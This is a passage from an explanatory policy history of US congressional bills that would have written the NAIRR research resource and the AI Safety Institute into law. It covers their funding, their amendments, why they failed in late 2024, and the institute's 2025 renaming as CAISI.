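Only the House text let NSF decide whether to create NAIRR at all. The NSF director would first have to determine that the pilot was successful, and the clause set no criteria for success. A supportive director could have gone ahead almost immediately, but one who disliked the project, or whose president did, could have declined and still complied with the law. The condition made sense as a safeguard against expanding a failed experiment, but it undercut the main reason for passing a statute, which was to protect NAIRR from changes of mind in the executive branch.

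The House version also directed NSF to seek partnerships with companies, universities and civil society groups that might contribute resources. The pilot was already doing something similar with donated computing and cloud credits.

### What the bill would have paid for

Neither the introduced bill nor the Senate substitute contained a dollar figure. Both required NAIRR to offer its four kinds of resource "subject to the availability of appropriations", but that condition did not apply to the duty to establish NAIRR within a year. If Congress had passed either text and then provided no new money, NSF would still have had to open a program office and choose an operator. It could have met its other obligations with whatever computers and data it could find, as it had for the pilot.

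Young's substitute did include one small source of money: it let the NSF office keep NAIRR's user fees and spend them on the program without waiting for an appropriation. Federal agencies must normally hand the fees they collect to the Treasury. The fees could have helped cover the cost of heavy users, but they could not have paid for much free access, since the bill described them as based on cost.

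Lofgren's substitute authorized $430 million a year for fiscal 2025 through 2030, or nearly $2.6 billion in total, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). The annual figure was $10 million below the one in the task force's draft bill, so the House committee was endorsing the plan at close to its full proposed funding. Lofgren told members that the legislation would "authorize and fund" NAIRR, but it could only authorize the funding.

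The Congressional Budget Office appears to have published no cost estimate for either bill. Committees often include one in the written report that accompanies a bill, but the Senate committee sent S. 2714 to the full chamber on December 17, 2024, without a written report, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2023). The best available cost estimate was still the task force's own, from almost two years earlier.

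The House figure equals about 60% of the $700 million that NSF received for AI research in fiscal 2023, so a NAIRR on that scale depended on new appropriations. NSF could have complied with the Senate bill by providing a resource hardly bigger than the pilot.

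## 2024: the Future of AI Innovation Act and the House bill for a safety institute

The CREATE AI Act covered NAIRR but not AISI. On April 18, 2024, when AISI was less than six months old, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that covered it, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178). The bill would have codified AISI and set up testing facilities, prize competitions, public datasets and alliances with other countries.

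### Who sponsored it and why

Todd Young (R-IN), John Hickenlooper (D-CO) and Marsha Blackburn (R-TN), all members of Cantwell's committee, introduced the bill with her. Five more senators joined later: Roger Wicker (R-MS), Mike Rounds (R-SD), Ben Ray Luján (D-NM), Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (D-NY) and Kyrsten Sinema (I-AZ). Counting Cantwell, the bill's backers were four Democrats, four Republicans and one independent.

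The sponsors talked more about competition than about danger. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, Cantwell said that government and company experts would work together on standards and new ways to assess AI. Hickenlooper wanted AISI to develop research and standards without the country losing its lead. Young argued that voluntary standards would leave room for innovation while accounting for risks, and wanted AI to reflect democratic values.

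Blackburn had the most specific goals. She wanted Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her home state, to help build facilities for creating new materials. She also wanted the government to identify rules that held AI back, and she hoped AI could help detect fentanyl and improve border security.

Both Democrats mentioned the safety institute in their press statements, and neither Republican did. This suggests that the bill's other programs helped win Republican support for writing AISI into law, though press statements are weak evidence of motive.

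Cantwell and Young had jointly sponsored an earlier bill that led to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. They based parts of S. 4178 on the committee's recommendations.

### AISI in the April text

U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains the bill as introduced in April and the version the committee formally reported in December. The April version gave NIST a year to establish AISI under a director who would report to the head of NIST.

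The institute had to research how to measure the safety, security and interpretability of AI models, and work with other agencies and companies on regular tests of what models could do, which could include red-teaming. It also had to study how models behave after someone retrains them.

AISI would then write voluntary guidelines on subjects including weaknesses in models, incidents in which AI caused harm, the labeling of AI-generated content, and privacy and other rights. Its mission also included helping federal agencies adopt AI.

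Existing law already let NIST do most of this work, and the bill would have required NIST to do much of it. But the bill would have given NIST no new power over companies. AISI would have assessed AI systems from public information and whatever companies chose to share, and a separate clause ruled out any new enforcement authority.

The director could hire ordinary staff as needed. The bill also expanded NIST's power to appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual federal hiring process, raising the limit from 15 to 30 and extending the power to the end of 2035. The limit covered NIST as a whole and did not cap the size of AISI.

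### Testbeds, prizes, data and allies

The bill required NIST to start a program of testbeds within 180 days, in coordination with the Department of Energy and NSF. The program would use the computers and expertise of the department's national laboratories. Testers would prioritize security risks, such as models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Where necessary, they could work in classified facilities, which the laboratories have because of their nuclear weapons work.

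Companies could also volunteer their foundation models for testing. These models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The program would measure their accuracy and bias, look for unexpected behavior and, where officials thought it appropriate, publish the findings for a general audience.

The White House science office would draw up a list of "grand challenges" in fields such as chip design, manufacturing and the safety of AI applications. Within a year of that list, federal agencies would have to announce at least three prize competitions or other research investments. The office would also have to choose 20 government datasets to create or improve for AI, favoring data that companies were unlikely to pay for. Agencies would award grants for that work if Congress provided the money.

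The Commerce and State Departments and the White House science office would seek to form a coalition of like-minded governments to cooperate on AI standards. NSF would support joint research with other countries. GAO would have a year to report on federal laws and regulations that hinder AI innovation.

The April text contained no dollar figure for AISI or the testbeds. Nor did it include an end date for either.

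### The July letter

On July 29, 2024, two days before the committee voted, more than 45 companies, technology groups and AI safety advocates urged Congress to pass the bill. They argued that Congress should write AISI at NIST into law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week.

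Companies and safety advocates often disagree about AI laws, but both stood to gain from this one. Developers would get a government partner that could test their models but not punish them, and safety advocates would get a public testing body that a new administration could not simply close.

### The markup of July 31

The committee had pulled the bill from the agenda of a May meeting, according to DLA Piper (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported several more delays over policy and scheduling. It also reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill.

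The committee adopted a substitute from Cantwell and Young, not Cruz's replacement text, and approved the bill by voice vote. Cruz's attempt to cancel President Biden's AI executive order failed.

#### A narrower institute

The reported text kept the general structure of the April version but gave AISI fewer duties. It reduced the mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. AISI would still assess AI systems, but the text now described it as "supporting" red-teaming. The text dropped the duties to track harmful incidents, protect privacy and other rights, and help agencies adopt AI. It also dropped the requirement for an institute director.

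The word "safety" no longer appeared in AISI's section except in the names of the institute and its consortium; the text referred to "reliable and secure" AI instead. This change probably made the institute easier for Republicans to accept, but it gave future officials less legal reason to study anything beyond reliability and security.

Other changes favored AISI. NIST would have to establish it within 90 days instead of a year, and the section would become part of NIST's founding statute. NIST and the Department of Energy would share responsibility for the testbeds, which would end after seven years. The prize program became optional, with a five-year limit.

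The reported text also required NIST to reimburse the Department of Energy for the use of the national laboratories' computers and expertise, unless officials waived the rule. The bill still authorized no money for AISI or the testbeds. Without new appropriations, NIST would have had to pay for each test at a national laboratory from the same funds as its other work.

#### Amendments that passed

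The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) traces four additions back to amendments by Young, Ted Budd of North Carolina and Cruz.

Young's amendment would have created a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement) to raise private money for NIST's work. NIST could have transferred between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation from money authorized for the agency. The foundation could also have given money to NIST, so donations could have paid for work at AISI. It would have had to name its donors every year and refuse money from certain foreign countries.

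Budd, a Republican, added a condition that kept China out of the planned alliances on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that it had met its commitments to the World Trade Organization. Officials would then have to explain to Congress why cooperation served national security. The Future of Life Institute thought the condition could block useful technical talks on AI safety with China, a major AI developer.

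One of Cruz's amendments had little to do with AISI and applied to the whole government. Within seven days of the bill's enactment, the president would have to forbid agencies to require, recommend or encourage any of 13 ideas about race, sex and the design of AI. Some were claims that few people defend, such as that one race is inherently superior. Others were common recommendations that developers design AI to prevent "disparate impacts" (worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended them), adjust data for the same purpose, and check for such effects before releasing a system.

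The ban would have complicated NIST's existing duty to support standards for detecting bias in AI. NIST could probably still have published a way to measure bias, but it could not have advised companies to check for disparate impacts before release.

IT Brew (2024) reported that critics thought Cruz wanted to undo protections in Biden's executive order, and quoted one who said the amendment would destroy the bill. But Democrats and their allies had a majority on the committee, so the amendment could hardly have passed if all of them had opposed it. The sponsors may have accepted it to move the bill forward. The committee's press release that day described the bill at length but did not mention the amendment.

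Cruz's other successful amendment covered "temporary fellows", which included consultants, contractors and anyone else who worked for an agency under the bill without being a federal employee. They would have to certify that they would not do work reserved for government officials. Inspectors general would audit agencies' use of them every year and identify who paid them. The Future of Life Institute warned that the amendment could discourage experts AISI needed, although the disclosure would have shown whether AI companies were paying people who worked on government AI policy.

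### What would happen in a test

Suppose a company has a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the reported Senate text, a test might go like this:

1. The company volunteers the model. Nothing in the bill requires it to do so.
2. NIST and the Department of Energy test it, in a classified laboratory if necessary.
3. The company marks the information it has provided as confidential. That exempts the information from public records requests, and only the company and NIST may have access to it.
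4. The testers find that the model gives dangerous help and warn the company. They have no power under the bill to delay its release.

Read literally, the confidentiality rule denied the Department of Energy access to confidential material in a program the department was supposed to help run. The bill also left unclear whether test results would count as the company's confidential content. If they did, NIST could share them with other agencies only in combined form, without identifying details. The Future of Life Institute wanted an exception so that AISI could alert defense and homeland security officials.

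### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), on September 9, 2024. He introduced it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. The committee amended and approved it by voice vote two days later, at the same meeting as the CREATE AI Act. The bill's cosponsors included eight Democrats and three Republicans, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

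OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

As introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) calls for a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST, with NIST's head or a designee as director. The text does not mention AISI, but the center would have done much the same work, so NIST would presumably have converted the existing office. The center's name does not include the word "safety", though the bill uses it repeatedly to describe the center's purpose and research.

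The bill allowed but did not require the center to evaluate models, research better ways to measure them, advise federal agencies on AI risks, and work with allies and international standards organizations. It did require NIST to support research on AI risks over several time spans and to assess how people could use AI to threaten national or economic security. NIST also had to form a consortium and send Congress the center's budget and goals every year.

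| | Senate bill as reported (S. 4178) | House bill as introduced (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| When NIST must create it | Within 90 days of enactment | No deadline; only if money is available |
| Leader | Not specified | Head of NIST or a designee |
| Main work | Assess AI, support red-teaming, develop test methods and security tools | Evaluate AI, research measurement methods, advise agencies on risks |
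| Legal force of that work | Mandatory | Mostly optional, with some required research and risk assessment |
| Testbeds with national laboratories | Yes, for seven years | None |
| Prizes, datasets and alliances | Yes | Only international engagement by the center |
| NIST's special hiring power | Up to 30 experts, through 2035 | Up to 15 experts, through 2029 |
| Limits on regulation | No new enforcement power | No new enforcement or regulatory power; agencies may not regulate a company with information it shared |
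| Authorized sum | None for AISI | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| End date for the institute or center | None | Six years after enactment |

The bills also differed on what would happen if Congress appropriated no money. The Senate bill would still have required NIST to establish AISI within 90 days and pay for it from existing funds. The House bill would have required the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", which would have protected NIST from an unfunded duty but given officials a reason to wait.

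The House bill's $10 million covered only one year, although the center was to last for six. At the same meeting, the same committee voted to authorize 43 times as much each year for NAIRR. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), also lists the $10 million.

The House bill would have given the center less lasting protection than the Senate bill, which would have kept AISI in law until Congress repealed it. Under the House bill, the center's statutory basis would have expired after six years unless Congress passed another law. That sunset could have served as a trial period, forcing Congress to review a young body in a fast-changing field. But Congress often misses such deadlines, and missing this one would have left the center without a statutory basis, the position AISI was already in.

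### "Regulatory capture"

Cruz made the main case against the Senate bill. In his opening statement at the markup, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he said the day's AI bills were first steps toward European-style regulation.

He argued that wealthy AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products and then placed former employees in government to write the rules. He said the resulting bureaucracy would protect those companies from smaller competitors, and he called this "regulatory capture". He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on fake explicit images of real people.

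The sponsors mainly answered that everything in the bill was voluntary. They put the word "voluntary" in the title of the bill's first part, and the text gave NIST no new enforcement authority. Lucas had made the same point about the House committee's bills. They were right about the wording of the bills, under which AISI could not have fined a company, licensed a model or demanded access to one.

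Even so, voluntary guidelines can become hard to ignore. A federal agency could require its suppliers to follow them, a court could consider them when deciding whether a developer had been careless, and a later Congress could make them mandatory. The sponsors seem to have recognized that such standards have effects, because they told GAO to consider them in its study of barriers to innovation. Large companies can usually absorb the cost of following new guidelines more easily than startups.

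Cruz also had some reason to worry about influence, since AISI's head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI and the largest developers belonged to AISI's consortium. But rejecting the bill would not have removed that influence, because AISI was already operating. The reported Senate text would have required annual public accounts of the foundation's donors and annual reports to Congress on what consortium members contributed.

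The House bill had a firmer safeguard against regulation. It barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company with information the company had given NIST for the center's work. It also stated that companies did not have to share any data.

### Too little power

The Future of Life Institute objected to that safeguard as "highly risky". If the center learned from a company's own data that a model was dangerous, a regulator could not use that information against the company, however serious the danger. Regulators could still act on evidence from other sources, but there might not be any for an unreleased model.

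The sponsors included the clause because companies could refuse testing and would have less reason to agree if the results might lead to penalties. The Future of Life Institute partly agreed, since it considered an exemption from public records requests appropriate as long as testing remained voluntary. The two sides disagreed less about secrecy than about whether the government should ever be able to act on the test results.

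The group's broader complaint was that both bills depended on developers' cooperation. A developer with a worrying model could decline to submit it, and neither bill provided a remedy. The group also wanted government staff to have clearer authority to run their own tests, arguing that an impartial public tester could do work that companies were unlikely to do themselves. This second criticism applied more to the Senate bill, which included a duty to "support" red-teaming, than to the House bill, which expressly allowed the center to conduct evaluations.

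The group also considered $10 million too little and feared that private donors to the new foundation could influence AISI's priorities. It wanted Congress to ignore donations when setting the institute's budget. Its complaint about staffing was weaker because it treated 15 and 30 as the total number of employees each bill allowed, when those figures limited only NIST's special appointments.

The Center for AI Policy supported both bills despite their limits. It praised the Senate committee for approving S. 4178 in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), then "strongly" endorsed the House bill in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024). The group wanted stricter rules, but a permanent testing body was still useful to it because any future law requiring tests would need people who knew how to run them.

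## Late 2024: why the first bills ran out of time

By September 11, 2024, committees in both chambers had approved a total of four bills to write AISI and NAIRR into law. The 118th Congress had less than four months left, and it ended on January 3, 2025, without a floor vote on any of them.

After a markup vote, the committee must still file the bill with the full chamber, which in the Senate puts it on the calendar, the list of bills ready for floor action. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, filed both Senate bills, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, without written reports in the last three weeks of the Congress. The dates come from GovInfo, the government's online document archive, for the first bill and from the U.S. Congress action list for the second. The House Science Committee apparently never filed either of its bills.

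| Bill | Committee vote | Formally reported | Floor vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, Senate (S. 2714) | July 31 | December 17 | None |
| CREATE AI Act, House (H.R. 5077) | September 11 | No | None |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate (S. 4178) | July 31 | December 18 | None |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, House (H.R. 9497) | September 11 | No | None |

### The autumn letters

Members of Congress left Washington in late September to campaign. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch in the lame duck* (2024) noted that only a short "lame-duck" session would follow, between the election and the new Congress. Supporters of the bills focused on that session.

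On September 26, 14 trade associations and advocacy groups asked House leaders to pass the CREATE AI Act, either on its own or as part of a must-pass bill. A letter with 78 signers followed on November 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024). About two-thirds of the signers were universities, and the rest included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The signers asked Congress to fund NAIRR as well as authorize it.

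On October 21, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of both parties, urging them to authorize AISI before the end of the Congress. They argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes and might otherwise write the rules for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities in the coalition (*Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI, Google and Lockheed Martin signed, as did Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on the dangers of advanced AI.

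Some companies also hoped that a federal body would head off state laws. *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), a letter from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), warned that California and possibly other states would act if Congress did not. TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, was tracking 473 state AI bills, up from 69 in 2023, and wanted a federal law to override them. The AISI bills contained no general override, so SIIA presumably hoped that states would feel less need to regulate once a federal body was testing AI models.

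SIIA also told the leaders that an authorization would need to come with money. It said NIST was paying for AISI out of other resources, and that the institute had "nowhere near the level of funding" of its British counterpart.

Center for AI Policy's *Coalition urges Congress to pass responsible AI legislation before year end* describes another letter, in which twelve organizations asked Congress to pass AI bills that had already cleared committee. The letters show that support was broad, but they are weaker evidence of how hard anyone lobbied, because signing a letter takes little effort. The groups also asked for different things. SIIA wanted Congress to pass 19 proposals, while TechNet's first request was an override of state law, which was in neither AISI bill. A leader with time for one or two AI bills could not have told from these lists which ones industry would fight for.

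### A deal that did not survive the election

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were negotiating an AI deal for the lame-duck session. Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post election* (2024), published on Election Day, said the deal could include some research bills. A source told Axios the talks were going well.

The most promising larger bill was the NDAA. On September 20 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jack Reed and Republican Roger Wicker, filed a package of 93 amendments to it, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). That allowed talks with the House on a final text. Wicker had cosponsored S. 4178, the AISI bill, so one of the NDAA's main negotiators supported it.

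Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November. Donald Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's AI executive order, which put AISI's future in doubt. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* still found members of both parties optimistic about an AISI bill during the lame-duck session, Republicans more so than Democrats. The NDAA was one possible route for passing it.

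The chance to pass the bills as part of the annual defense bill, the NDAA, ended on December 7, 2024, when the House and Senate armed services committees released its final text. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) describes the NDAA as the last bill expected to carry AI legislation in that Congress and says that many AI bills were left out. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) lists the NAIRR authorization among those omitted.

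Three days later Schumer told the Senate that the wider talks had failed. He said that he and Johnson had agreed that committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). He said they felt "quite good" about it until the election, after which Senate Republicans "chose to walk away". He thanked two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and blamed a "handful" of others.

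### The House task force reports

On December 17, the day Cantwell filed the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan House task force on AI published its report. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had introduced the House's AISI bill, led the task force, which House leaders had set up in February. Its members adopted the report unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*.

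Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said in a statement published by Augusta Free Press that the 273-page report recommended codifying NAIRR. A few days earlier, Anna Eshoo, the CREATE AI Act's House sponsor, had said that the draft mentioned her bill throughout.

The task force report's position on AISI is harder to establish. In 2026 MeriTalk described Obernolte's plan to write the renamed institute into law as building on the task force's recommendations. That claim is looser than Beyer's and came much later, and the report could have supported NIST's work on testing AI without asking Congress to make AISI permanent.

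The report came too late to affect the defense bill, and Congress had only a few working days left. Obernolte presented it as advice for future Congresses.

### Republican opposition

Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (December 12, 2024) gives the most direct explanation for the failure. Axios reported that lawmakers had hoped to put several AI measures into must-pass legislation but could not because of a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz. Cruz objected to bills such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, saying he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

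This fits Schumer's complaint about a handful of senators, and Cruz's conduct since July. At the markup, Cruz had proposed replacing the AISI bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it. No other senator supported that amendment. But a senator without support in committee can still do a lot to stop a bill at the end of a Congress, when there is little time to get around an objection.

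Young, the bill's lead Republican, told Axios that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection to it". But Cruz's warning about regulatory capture was a substantive objection, whether or not it was right. In Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also mentioned Republican concerns that AISI's remit was too broad. SIIA had acknowledged in its letter that members of Congress had concerns about authorizing the body.

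The evidence that Cruz blocked the CREATE AI Act is weaker. Seven members of his committee had voted against it, but Axios did not name it among the bills he was blocking. He also had no vote in the House, where Republicans controlled the schedule and neither bill reached the floor. House leaders may have seen no point in passing bills that would fail in the Senate, though this is an inference.

### What the election changed

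Schumer had an obvious interest in blaming Republicans, but others had predicted what he described. On November 12, Axios' *What to watch tech lame duck* (2024) said that Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks and take control. The next day, Castro told Roll Call that lawmakers might "hit pause" on AISI until the new session.

The election also strengthened Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee. Republicans who liked the AISI bill now had reason not to push it through over his opposition, since they would need his cooperation in January and could then write a version they preferred.

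Still, the election does not explain why the bills made no progress before November. The Senate committee had repeatedly delayed its votes until just before the August recess, and Cruz's objections were already months old by then. Most likely, a small group of Republicans opposed the AISI bill from the start, and the election removed other Republicans' incentive to overcome that opposition.

### Too little time and no larger bill

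On November 12, Congress had 24 legislative days left in the year. A week later, Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said the CREATE AI Act would have to be attached to must-pass legislation because Congress had so much else to do. He called the bill "low-hanging fruit" and remained optimistic.

The Senate can pass a bill that nobody opposes with very little floor time, as it did on December 3 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Cruz's bill against publishing intimate images without consent. The crowded schedule mattered mainly because the AI research bills had opponents. Without unanimous consent, each would have needed days of debate, and the Senate had few days to spare.

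Larger bills were also available to carry AI legislation. Congress passed the NDAA on December 18, and its AI provisions were the first and probably the only ones to get through the 118th Congress, as Sokler, Hecht and colleagues reported in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). The provisions mostly directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and do similar work, but one established an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency. Lawmakers were therefore willing to put an AI body into law that December, but this one belonged to a defense agency and fit the bill's subject.

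AISI and NAIRR belonged to civilian agencies, so the negotiators needed other committees, including Cruz's, to agree. The negotiators also left out a non-AI bill to renew the National Quantum Initiative, another civilian research program.

A stopgap spending bill was the remaining way to pass the AI bills. The Washington Times (2024) reported on December 19 that Trump had demanded a smaller version without most of its unrelated measures. Schumer had announced the collapse of the AI talks nine days earlier, so Trump's demand does not seem to explain the AI bills' failure.

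### Different texts and different costs

The House and Senate had not agreed on a text for either AISI or NAIRR. The AISI coalition wrote in its letter that the two chambers "must come together on final legislation", and TechNet complained that bills covering similar systems defined AI differently. The two versions of the CREATE AI Act also differed on NSF's duty to establish NAIRR and on funding.

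Negotiators often settle differences like these, and neither Schumer nor Cruz blamed the differences for the bills' failure. Cruz's amendment to S. 4178 on race, sex and AI design, which had no counterpart in the House bill, would probably have been the hardest part to reconcile. But the talks seem to have ended before the wording of the bills became the main obstacle.

Cost is a better explanation for the failure of the NAIRR bills than of the AISI bills. In May, a policy blueprint from Schumer, Young, Rounds and Martin Heinrich had called for $32 billion a year in nondefense AI spending. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at the research firm Beacon Policy Advisors, told Roll Call that it might be hard to win support for this if Republicans wanted broad spending cuts. The House version of the CREATE AI Act, at $430 million a year, would have been open to the same objection.

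The AISI bills were cheap by comparison. H.R. 9497 authorized $10 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that S. 4178 would not affect direct spending, which is spending outside the annual appropriations bills. The office did not estimate how much the bill would cost in annual appropriations.

### How other AI bills fared

The committee that approved S. 4178 had also approved several AI bills without a safety institute. If S. 4178 failed because of the idea of a safety institute, those bills should have done better.

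| Senate bill | Main purpose | Formally reported | Floor vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Testing and reporting rules for some AI systems, with fines | December 18 | None |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Pilot program to test AI systems for weaknesses | December 17 | None |
| Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Grants for hosting AI standards meetings | August 1 | None by December 6 |
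| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Scholarships, research awards and guidance for schools | August 1 | None by December 6 |

S. 3312 had unusually strong backing. Its sponsor was John Thune, whom Senate Republicans had just chosen as their next leader, and GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists three other Republicans and four Democrats as cosponsors. But it got no further than S. 4178 did. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* shows that both bills reached the calendar on the same day.

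The comparison is imperfect because S. 3312 would have regulated companies and S. 4178 would not. GovTech reports that Cruz opposed Thune's bill as well. The other three bills are better comparisons. They would have created no safety institute, the budget office found that they imposed no duties on private companies, and one of them, S. 3849, authorized only $5 million. None of them passed, so dropping the institute would probably not have been enough to save S. 4178.

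Cantwell's late filing seems to have made little difference. She filed S. 3849 and S. 4394 only a day after the July markup, but both were still waiting for a floor vote in December. According to The Lobby's *AI LEAD Act*, the Senate Homeland Security Committee reported another AI bill on September 10, with a written report, and it got no floor vote either. The Lobby's *TEST AI Act of 2024* lists that bill as calendar number 722. The CREATE AI Act was 721, S. 3312 was 723 and S. 4178 was 725. The numbers are nearly consecutive, so Cantwell was apparently clearing her committee's backlog before she handed the chair to Cruz. That would leave sponsors an official text to reuse.

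### What the leaders chose

Schumer had worked on AI for more than a year and was a cosponsor of S. 4178. He could have tried to bring it up over Republican objections, and Axios had suggested in November that he might hold a vote on an AI package just to embarrass Republicans. He did not try this with either bill. Axios reported that the Democrats' main priority after the election was confirming as many of Biden's judges as possible. In the speech where he announced the end of the AI talks, Schumer first discussed disaster relief and two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board.

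Spending the time on judges was reasonable, because federal judges serve for life and Democrats were about to lose the power to confirm them, whereas a research bill with Republican sponsors could be reintroduced. Johnson could have scheduled votes on the House bills, which had passed their committee without a recorded dissent, but he did not.

Wald had warned that a delay would send the CREATE AI Act "back to the drawing board", partly because some of its champions, including Eshoo, were leaving Congress. Young was staying, and he told Axios he would reintroduce the AISI bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else".

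## 2025: a new administration keeps both bodies and the bills are rewritten

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other orders, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended the instruction behind the NAIRR pilot and much of AISI's early work. Three days later, Trump replaced the order with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also directed White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

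Neither body closed. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the revocation did not undo AISI, which the Commerce Department had created under its own powers. An NSF spokesman confirmed that the NAIRR pilot was still in effect, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025). The 2020 act still gave both agencies legal authority for the work. But no law or order now required them to continue it in this form, so the future of both bodies depended on the new administration.

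### Departures and layoffs

AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. During her year in the job, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

Two weeks later, news organizations reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said that all probationary staff expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that probationary employees are typically in their first year or two in a post. AISI was 15 months old, so many of its staff were probably on probation.

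The layoffs on March 3 were much smaller. NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 2% of its workforce. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices handling semiconductor subsidies and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals. So the people who tested AI models seem to have kept their jobs in this round, although the figures do not cover anyone who resigned.

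A statute would not necessarily have protected AISI's staff, because the 2024 bills would have required or allowed NIST to set up an institute but did not set a minimum number of employees. Congressional appropriators did protect NIST's budget. In their compromise spending bill for fiscal 2026, they rejected the White House's request to cut it by $325 million, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

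### AISI becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had no power to limit anyone because its guidelines and testing were voluntary.

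Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would remain in NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for national security risks. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were also among the main concerns of Biden's order. CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations and work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on testing methods.

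Other duties were new or had a new emphasis. CAISI would assess rival countries' AI systems, including for possible backdoors (hidden ways to control a system or get into it). It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list did not include labeling AI-generated content, which had been one of AISI's first assignments.

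Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described the new name as a sign that the administration was moving away from safety and toward rapid growth. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for an AISI statute in 2024, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The list of duties supports MacKenzie's view on model testing. But the body's purpose did change, because it had promoted cooperation on AI safety and now had orders to resist foreign rules.

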